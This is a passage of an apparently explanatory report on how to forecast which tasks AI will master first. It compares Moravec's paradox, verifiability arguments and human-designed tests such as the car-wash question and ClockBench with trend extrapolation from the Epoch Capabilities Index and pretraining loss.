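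Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics extended the prediction to the whole American labour market in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). Schaal had three AI models score more than 19,000 work tasks on four factors: how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how much the task depends on know-how that is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. On average, management, science and technical jobs scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least. Among individual occupations, online merchants ranked near the top and oil-field labourers near the bottom.

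The result can't confirm Erdil's theory, because the AI models were applying it. Their instructions gave debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data. The index is still useful because it turns the theory into a ranking of hundreds of occupations, which researchers can compare with what happens. Schaal's scores also correlate negatively with three well-known indices of exposure to AI and automation from before the spread of language models.

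### Narayanan's case against the paradox

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejected the paradox in January 2026. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that researchers have repeated it for decades without testing it. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the two ratings against each other. The result would depend on how the researchers chose the sample. Narayanan sorts tasks into a two-by-two grid:

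| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices |

The top left cell contains countless tasks that nobody writes papers about, such as measuring how bright a picture is. Programmers automate thousands of them every day. The bottom right cell is just as full, but serious researchers mostly avoid problems on which they can make no progress, such as reading an undeciphered ancient script. They prefer to work on soccer, because people show that it is possible, and web search, because it saves a lot of work.

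Ignoring those two cells can create a paradox out of nothing. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and AI, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people, and 10 are easy only for AI. In a balanced grid like this one, the correlation between human and machine difficulty is the product of the two matching cells, minus the product of the two mismatched cells, divided by the square of the number of tasks in a row:

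(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) ÷ 50² = 0.6

Difficulty for people would then be a fairly good guide to difficulty for AI. But if researchers talk about all 20 mismatched tasks and only two from each matching cell, the correlation among the tasks they talk about is

(2 × 2 − 10 × 10) ÷ 12² = −0.67

If they drop the matching cells altogether it falls to −1, although no task has become any easier or harder.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had a similar suspicion five years before *Mind Children* appeared. Newell (1983) called it a myth that higher reasoning is easy to automate and recognition is hard. He traced the myth to a division of labour between researchers who wrote programs for games, proofs and puzzles and those who built systems that recognised letters and speech. He thought it grew out of the first group's view that recognition had little intellectual depth.

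Narayanan's claim that nobody has tested the paradox needs some qualification. *CogToM* (2026), a test of how well language models work out what people perceive, know and want, compared the models' accuracy with how often two human experts agreed on the answers. The two measures were similar for most kinds of question, but for one group of kinds, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models' average accuracy was only 30% to 80%. The test covers a small part of human ability, and agreement between experts is only a rough measure of how easy a question is.

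The selection argument seriously weakens the general rule, but it does less damage to Moravec's original comparison between reasoning and physical skill. A reader of AI as Normal Technology defended that comparison without appealing to evolution, arguing that 32 bytes can describe a chess position, while no realistic amount of data fully describes a flower. A forecaster interested in jobs also has good reason to leave out some of the tasks that are hard for everyone, because nobody is employed to do them. One of Narayanan's examples is building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would surround a star to collect its energy.

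Predicting stock prices is a bigger problem for Erdil's view. The skill is recent and never helped anyone's ancestors survive, and traders have enormous amounts of data, so his conditions imply that AI should be able to do it early. It stays hard because prices already reflect most of what traders know. Evolution may explain why machines lag behind people at some tasks, but it can't explain why people and machines both do badly at others.

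### Does reasoning depend on older skills?

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story itself. Moravec had praised 1970s reasoning programs such as STRIPS, which could work out how to stack blocks. These programs did well in narrow settings with complete rules and failed in messier ones. Reasoning about a court case or an experiment takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that engineers can build without the much older abilities it depends on.

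Moravec would have agreed with much of this. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it worked only because unconscious knowledge of the physical world supported it. He listed common sense among the things computers did a million times worse than people, and expected human-like reasoning to come last, after robots had learned to see, move and imagine. The reasoning he called easy started from a small amount of clean information that people had prepared.

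Language models are a problem for both Moravec's and Narayanan's views. They learned a good deal of common sense from text, without a body and before household robots could cook dinner, which is not the order Moravec expected. They also show that a system can reason about many everyday matters without first having an animal's senses and movements. Narayanan could fairly answer that the text was written by people who had both.

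He himself attributes the limits of AI reasoning to the feedback and knowledge available, not to biology. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each immediately, but no one can give a legal program instant, accurate verdicts on millions of arguments. A medical AI, like a doctor, is limited by what medical research has discovered.

Narayanan thinks the paradox has misled people in both directions. They see AI succeed at chess and expect it to run a government soon, or they see clumsy robots and assume that manual jobs are safe. Robotics could change as suddenly as computer vision, which was a standard example of a hard problem until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but they needed fast graphics chips.

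He would rather have society adapt to existing technology than predict the next breakthrough, because even important inventions spread slowly. Factories, for example, took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. This is sensible advice for a government deciding how to help displaced drivers, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what AI will be able to do in 2030.

### Checkable answers as a rival predictor

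In *Verifiability*, Karpathy proposes a way to predict the order of automation without referring to evolution. He says the best question to ask about a job in the 1980s was whether someone could write down its exact steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. Neural networks don't need the steps, but they do need a measure of success, so the best question now is whether an AI can practise the task. To practise, it must be able to start again after a failure, make many attempts efficiently, and have a program score each one.

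The reason is how developers train models. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes reinforcement learning with automatic checks as the year's major addition to training. Models that practised on mathematics and coding puzzles learned by themselves to break problems into intermediate steps. Where no automatic check exists, developers have to train models by imitation or hope that skills from other tasks carry over. Karpathy therefore expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine common sense with knowledge of a particular situation.

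The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the same idea into a law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is more verifiable if everyone agrees on what a good answer is, if checks are fast and accurate, and if a computer can run many checks at once and rank partly successful attempts. A sudoku takes a while to solve but seconds to check. Anyone can invent a new diet in a minute, but finding out whether it works takes years.

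Unlike a skill's evolutionary age, its verifiability can change. Wei points out that an answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. A company that builds such a checker can help AI master a task sooner. Karpathy said in a 2026 talk, which Dubach summarises in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, that models do best at whatever the laboratories put into training. One example was the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chess had always been perfectly checkable, so verifiability alone didn't produce the improvement.

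Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks. But he also observes that a benchmark rarely becomes popular unless its answers are easy to check, which is much the same selection effect that Narayanan found in the paradox. If researchers mostly measure checkable tasks, most of the progress they record will be on checkable tasks. The law also applies only to tasks that are possible to solve, and forecasters often don't know which tasks those are.

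It can also be hard to tell whether an answer is checkable. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes how the programmer Tim Bray read an AI-written biography of himself and found many small errors that only he would have noticed. The facts were verifiable in principle, but it would have been impractical for a training program to ask him to check every attempt. A checker that worked for any subject would remove much of the difference between tasks. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* mentions rumours in 2025 that OpenAI had one, but by April 2026 no such product had appeared.

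### Where the accounts disagree

Erdil and Karpathy both expect rapid progress in mathematics and software, so success there doesn't favour either of their theories. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits both equally well. Both also expect AI to master plumbing late. Plumbing needs evolutionarily old physical skills, and it is hard to practise because a robot that floods a kitchen can't simply reset it. Narayanan would not make that prediction.

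The two theories differ on when AI will learn to write novels. Erdil expects this early, because fiction is recent in evolutionary terms and there are millions of books to learn from. Karpathy's account implies that it should come late, because no program can reliably tell a great novel from a dull one. Sales figures wouldn't solve this, because they arrive too slowly for training and depend on a lot besides the writing.

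Erdil's and Karpathy's accounts also disagree about walking over rubble, but in the opposite direction. Erdil's conditions imply that AI will master it late, because it is an ancient skill on which animals' lives depended. Karpathy's requirements imply that AI will master it early if the simulated physics is accurate enough, because a simulator can put a virtual robot on the same rubble a million times and record whether it falls. Moravec foresaw this kind of practice in 1991, when he imagined a robot rehearsing beef Stroganoff in simulation until it stopped banging its elbow on the cabinet.

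Erdil and Narayanan disagree most clearly about running a company. Large organisations are new and executives differ hugely, which suggests to Erdil that AI will soon do important parts of the job. Narayanan expects the lack of feedback to hold AI back, since a chief executive can't try the same merger a thousand times. Erdil accepts that data will be especially scarce here, so they disagree about how far humans' weakness at the job makes up for that scarcity.

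The theories overlap more than these examples suggest, because a program that scores an AI's attempts also gives it data to learn from. Erdil could therefore say that checkable tasks meet his data condition, since the AI can generate as much experience as it needs. This leaves open whether a skill's evolutionary history adds anything once a forecaster knows how much practice an AI can get. Researchers could test this by comparing pairs of tasks that are equally easy to practise, one ancient and one recent, to see whether AI usually masters the recent one first.

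## The view that tests made for people mislead about AI

Researchers test AI to find out which tasks it masters first, and they have borrowed many of their tests from schools, professions and psychology. In those settings, a short exam can support a broad conclusion. A two-day bar exam can help show whether someone is ready for a legal career that may last forty years, because examiners can rely on two facts about the candidates. First, people who have one skill usually have similar ones, so someone who can apply contract law to an invented dispute can usually apply it to a real one. Second, no candidate has memorised more than a small fraction of the internet, so one who answers an unfamiliar question has probably worked it out.

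A simple formula shows how much depends on those facts:

odds of competence after a pass = odds before × (chance that a competent candidate passes ÷ chance that an incompetent one passes)

Suppose half the candidates for an exam are competent, and that 90% of the competent ones pass but only 10% of the others do. A candidate who passes is then 90% likely to be competent. If incompetent candidates could pass 80% of the time by recalling similar questions, passing the same exam with the same pass mark would raise the chance that a candidate is competent only from 50% to 53%.

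### Mitchell's case

Melanie Mitchell argued in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that neither fact holds for language models. Their training text may include the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called data contamination. GPT-4, for example, did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Memorization is the likelier explanation for a sharp fall at that date, though the later problems may also have been harder.

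Keeping the questions secret removes only part of the problem. A model can still piece together an answer from similar questions in its training data, without having the general ability the test is supposed to measure. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati.

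The assumption that skills go together fails for AI because its capabilities are jagged, so a model's success on one problem is a poor guide to its success on a similar one. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, as saying in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever takes language models seriously, and argued in 2023 that a network learns a model of the world by predicting text. Both claims can be true if a network learns a great deal but applies it badly to cases unlike its training. If so, its test score is poor evidence of how well it will do on tasks outside the test.

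Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a stronger claim in 2022, which Mitchell also quotes: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Mitchell accepts that text contains an enormous amount of information about the world. But people learn by acting on their surroundings, and she thinks the strangeness of AI's errors shows that any world model inside these systems is unlike ours. LeCun and Browning's claim is hard to test on the leading models of 2026, because developers also train them on images and reward them for solving problems.

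Mitchell's last complaint is about job forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Ten years later, AI had replaced no radiologists, and there was a shortage of them. Mitchell blames the habit of testing AI on separate tasks, such as classifying scans, when a job also requires people to see how its tasks fit together and adapt to the unexpected. AI could therefore classify scans roughly as well as Hinton predicted without replacing radiologists.

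### Irrelevant kiwis

One of Mitchell's examples is an arithmetic problem that a ten-year-old could do. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. Some models subtracted five and answered 185.

Researchers at Apple had added irrelevant details like this to problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic questions. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Accuracy fell by up to about 65%, and by about 17.5% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering.

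Those models were from 2024, and the difference between them suggests that better training reduces the weakness. Later successes in mathematics don't prove that it is gone, because Olympiad problems rarely include irrelevant facts. A model could win a gold medal and still be easily distracted by them.

### The car wash

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. Within days, Felix Wunderlich reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 of 53 models also said to walk. When he asked each model ten times, five were right every time and 33 were wrong every time.

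A few of the right answers rested on reasoning no better than that behind the wrong ones. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it made the same argument but concluded that he should walk.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated the cause. They used seven models with public weights, which let them calculate exactly how strongly each one favoured either answer:

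score = log(probability of "walk" ÷ probability of "drive")

A positive score favours walking. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that treated the car's presence as essential would favour driving at every distance, so its car-wash scores would stay below zero however near the car wash was. Instead, each model's car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as its coffee-shop scores:

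car-wash score at a given distance ≈ coffee-shop score at that distance − a roughly constant amount

Needing to bring the car made the models less likely to recommend walking, but didn't rule it out. Six of the seven recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving, but mainly because it had little preference for walking anywhere. Its score for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away was only 0.9. Changing the destination to a car wash usually lowered its score by 2.5, which gives −1.6 and favours driving.

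A correct answer to the car-wash question is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken account of the car. To address this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that usually differ by a word or two. In one pair, they changed a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. A model that reasons about the hidden requirement should change its answer when the requirement disappears. They asked ten models each question seven times, using the versions available in July 2026. The table gives results for four of the models and for the people who checked the questions.

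| | Chose the more demanding option when it was necessary | Chose it when it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

A test that used only the first kind of question would rank Claude Opus 4.6 first, with a perfect score. It came fourth on the pairs because it often said the car, or its equivalent, was needed when it wasn't. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two situations apart as well as people did. The human result is a little inflated, though, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which their raters largely agreed.

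The best models now usually get the original question right. In May 2026, Christopher Horrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, found that every GPT model he tried failed with its "thinking" setting off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. DeepSeek R1, which had failed in April, passed in May. But Mistral's new default model failed in all three of its modes, while the previous one had passed in two. Four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word with thinking off, so counts such as 42 out of 53 may include the same mistake several times.

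Models still make mistakes on questions closely related to the car-wash question. In Li and colleagues' July test, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time when the hidden requirement was that something had to be at the destination, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of hidden requirement. They recommended driving only 46% of the time when asked about going across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car. The car-wash question itself has become a poor test because thousands of people have discussed it online, and their discussions can end up in training data.

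### Telling the time

Alek Safar's ClockBench tests whether models can read a clock with hands, which most people learn to do at primary school. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Safar made 180 new clock images in 36 designs, so that they could not have appeared in training data, and wrote 720 questions about them. Models have to read the time or recognize that the hands show an impossible time, then answer questions such as what the clock would show if someone turned one of its hands.

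Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gave the result that made the test well known, 50.1% for the best model against 90.1% for people. Scores have changed quickly:

| | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Later leaderboard | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| AI Index 2026 | 50.1% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | 90.7% |

Between the first test and September 2026, models closed about two-thirds of the gap. The later leaderboard, on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, also shows that ability in one area can be a poor predictor of ability in another. GPT-5's ordinary chat version scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI sold as the stronger reasoner, scored 11.1%. It would be very surprising if the best mathematicians in a school class scored only a third as high as their classmates on a test of telling the time.

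Newer models may still depend on familiar positions of a clock's hands. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) built an image generator that draws clocks showing a requested time. They checked the drawings with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialist clock-reading program. A drawing passed if the reader placed both hands within six degrees of their requested positions, which is one minute for the minute hand. For times on the quarter-hour, 72% of drawings passed according to GPT-5.6, 63% according to Claude and 78% according to the specialist program. Human readers checked a sample and put the pass rate at 75%.

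For times like 7:23, the specialist program still passed 78% of the drawings, but GPT-5.6 passed only 51% and Claude 47%. The drawings were apparently no less accurate, so the two general models were probably misreading them. Image generators have a similar bias. Many of them tend to draw 10:10, the usual setting in watch advertisements, whatever time the user asks for. Of the readable clocks from one popular generator, 48% showed 10:10.

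IEEE Spectrum also reports that when a researcher named Conde and his colleagues distorted clock faces or put arrows on the hands, models often failed, while people had little difficulty.

### What the failures don't prove

Defenders of AI reply that critics keep testing weak or outdated models. This is a fair objection to the kiwi and first car-wash results, which included many small and old systems. Newer models have overcome some of these weaknesses but not others. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many picture problems that the best models of the year before had failed. But it still rated both models' reasoning about geometry as roughly equal to that of young children.

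People make similar mistakes. Wunderlich had a polling company put the car-wash question to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% said to drive, about the same as GPT-5's seven correct answers out of ten. Irrelevant numbers also mislead children. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils calculated an age from the numbers of animals, but nobody concluded that they couldn't add.

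This reply is more convincing for the car wash than for the clocks, on which people score about 90%. It also relies on a comparison with people who only had to press one of two buttons and had no reason to think hard. Li and colleagues' raters, who had instructions and training, did much better on similar questions, although the researchers had discarded questions on which the raters disagreed.

A model may also make an odd error because it fails to use an ability it has. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 attempts when a short prompt told it to reason in a set structure. With the same instructions inside a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, it answered correctly in 6 of 20 attempts with one version of the longer prompt and in none of 20 with another. The model could evidently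 connect the car with the car wash, but whether it did depended on the surrounding text.

However, a good result with one prompt does not prove that the prompt improved the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of reasoning instruction on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly helped a model tell when a requirement applied. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions mostly made it apply requirements that weren't there.

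How much a fragile ability matters depends on the forecast. Someone predicting what AI could do after a year of engineering should give weight to the best result, because developers can often make an occasional success reliable. But deciding whether an AI can handle a pharmacy's orders next month requires knowing how often it fails under ordinary conditions.

Narayanan's point about selection also counts against the critics. The Decoder notes that ClockBench is one of a group of tests made of tasks chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI, so it can't show how common such gaps are. And if a test designed for people can overstate a machine's ability, as Mitchell argues, it can also understate it. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about coloured grids, when it received the grids as rows of numbers. No model at the time did well with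 the pictures that people see.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind still measure AI against people, but they want a more careful comparison. They divide human intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing how far to trust your own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

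They propose giving an AI system many tasks for each faculty, then giving the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. They expect a serious weakness in any faculty, such as attention, to prevent a system from doing some things that most people can do, even if it reasons brilliantly. To limit contamination and the effects of task format, they want secret questions, outside auditors and several styles of task for every faculty.

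Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI. For instance, they define memory by how well a system keeps track of information, rather than dividing it into short-term and long-term memory, because that division may be unique to brains. They also expect AI to have abilities that their list leaves out. Some systems already sense their surroundings with lasers, and language models take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it.

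The profile would be far more informative than a single exam score, but it still relies on skills within each faculty being correlated. Recognising a dog's breed and reading a clock are both perception, but a model might be superb at the first and poor at the second, and an average would hide the difference. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a test may fail to isolate the faculty it is meant to measure, and that researchers have yet to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They also found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody could fill in a complete profile yet.

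### Lessons from a horse and a bouncing circle

Psychologists who study animals and infants can't assume that a correct response has the same cause as it would in a human adult. Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt their methods, and her best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine, partly because he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answer, and with questioners whose faces he couldn't see, and Hans failed both tests. He had been stopping his taps when he noticed tiny, involuntary changes in people's expressions.

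Research on infants shows how small an overlooked clue can be. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden circle with eyes try to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the babies later reached for the helper. The experimenters concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 a different group noticed that the circle had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helpful scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the shape that pushed the circle down, and when the circle bounced in both, the babies split evenly. The original team disputed this with new experiments, but when 37 laboratories repeated the 2007 experiment, they reported in 2024 that they had found no significant preference for the helper.

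A valid test of AI needs the same kind of control, in which researchers think of another way to get the right answer and remove it. Li and colleagues' pairs control for models that simply favour the cautious option. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis applied this kind of control to analogies. For example, if abc changes to abd, most people would change pqrs to pqrt. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on several sets of analogy problems. Lewis and Mitchell rearranged some letters of the alphabet or replaced them with symbols, and explained the new order in the question. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models tested did much worse, which suggests that those models had relied on the familiar alphabet.

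Researchers can also test how a system reached its answer. Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other reasoning models simpler puzzles based on ARC, and asked them to complete each grid and state the rule. When the grid was right, the models gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Their other rules for these grids were wrong or relied on some accidental feature of the examples. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because a model's stated rule may differ from whatever produced its answer.

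Even a test with excellent controls may not predict how well a system will work in practice. To check, researchers would have to give many models both the test and the work it is meant to represent, then see whether the models that score higher also do the work better. Tests that rate tasks by how long they take people need the same check. Examiners can rely on such a result for years because people change slowly, but AI researchers would have to repeat the check whenever developers changed their training methods, since new training can raise a model's test score without improving its work.

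## The view that forecasts should rest on AI's own record

A forecaster who distrusts every comparison between AI and people can measure how quickly AI has improved so far and extend the trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists this as one of four main ways to forecast AGI. For example, developers have increased the computation in their largest training runs four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and a forecaster can extend that trend without a theory of the brain.

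Ability is harder to track than computation because tests become less useful as scores approach the top. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the best accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. Experts score around 90%, which left little room to measure further progress. Past scores on one test are also of little help in predicting progress on another. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores for 2015, but couldn't have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

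### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's answer is to put many tests on one scale, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method adapts item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

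score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, and ARC-AGI is a puzzle test.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
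|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of results. It can still compare two models with no tests in common if other models' results link their tests. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any steady rise over time comes from the scores. Epoch then fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

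No point on this scale stands for human ability, so the index alone can't give a date for human-level AI. It also describes each model with a single number, which works best if a model that does well on one test also does well on the others, an assumption Mitchell rejects for AI.

### A steady trend and the scores that beat it

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Before that, according to Epoch AI, it rose by 6 points a year. At the newer rate, a year's progress would take a model from 50% to about 95% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but only to 75% on one like WeirdML.

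Epoch fitted this line to data from 1 September 2026. Extending it to 12 November gives a record of 168.0 and a 90% chance that the next record-setting model would score between 164.5 and 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch's newsletter put its score at 174, about five months ahead of the line. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it later that month.

A score at the top of the interval is surprising, but it doesn't prove that the trend has changed. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169 in September, was only about three points above the trend line. Over the summer, the record stayed at 162.5 while the line rose above it. From June to November, the record rose at a rate of about 27 points a year, but anyone can find a period of fast progress by choosing the starting month after seeing the data.

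The change in 2024 is much better established, and it shows how inaccurate a break in the trend can make a forecast. Extending Epoch's line for the earlier models gives a record of about 146 in November 2026, 28 points below the actual record of 174. The line would not reach 174 until early 2031.

A forecaster who follows only one measure of AI progress may miss an acceleration that appears on others. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on the second version of WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best, though other measures showed one around the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI suggested that developers' recent training hadn't focused on conditions like WeirdML's, which allow five attempts and no outside tools.

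### Pretraining loss

Companies also track how well a model predicts text before they train it with rewards. This first stage is pretraining, and its error measure is the loss:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported its models' losses on code from its own codebase that had been kept out of training. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

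In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, now works at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Choosing which part of the record to extend therefore matters more than any error in measuring either rate, and only nine months of data come after the rate changed.

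To choose, a forecaster needs to know what caused the acceleration. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI's help. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast rate should end once OpenAI has caught up.

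Evidence from another company points to a more lasting cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes another METR study, this one of Anthropic's internal data. It found that test scores for Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast around October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. But if AI is speeding up AI research, even extending the new, faster trend in a straight line could underestimate progress, since each better model would help build the next one sooner.

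Loss also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. In Epoch's September figures, the scores are about 129 and 147. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while the company's models learned to reason. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are 27 points apart on Epoch's index.

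In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, still finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. He published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki's. But a forecast of loss does not specify which abilities a model will have. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted it.

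### Forecasts that looked only at current AI

Erdil thinks this gap is the main weakness of extrapolation. He accepts that trends are often the better guide for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but argues that forecasters who start from current systems tend to imagine future ones as cheaper, better versions of the same thing.

In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, so machines would do best where success was measurable. Neural networks soon learned tasks that nobody could write rules for. The claim about measurable success has held up better, because developers can reward measurable success in training.

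A few years later, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described AI in their book *Prediction Machines* as a technology that makes prediction cheap. This fitted the systems of 2012 to 2019, which mostly learned from labelled examples to sort pictures or estimate risks. The description is still accurate, because a language model begins by learning to predict the next token, but it gave readers little reason to expect that a system trained this way would write software.

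Erdil gives the example of a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. The table didn't mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were among the most important abilities by 2025.

These forecasters assumed that a description of current AI would remain accurate, rather than extending a measured trend like Epoch's. Their failures are good evidence against predicting which abilities will appear from those that already exist, but weaker evidence against predicting next year's score on an established test. Another of Erdil's cases is closer to trend extrapolation. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their fields had covered in the previous 20 years, and extended their answers to a date at least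 a century away. An answer of 10%, for instance, would imply another 180 years. The method assumed a constant pace, but deep learning changed the pace that same year.

### Acemoglu's estimate of economic growth

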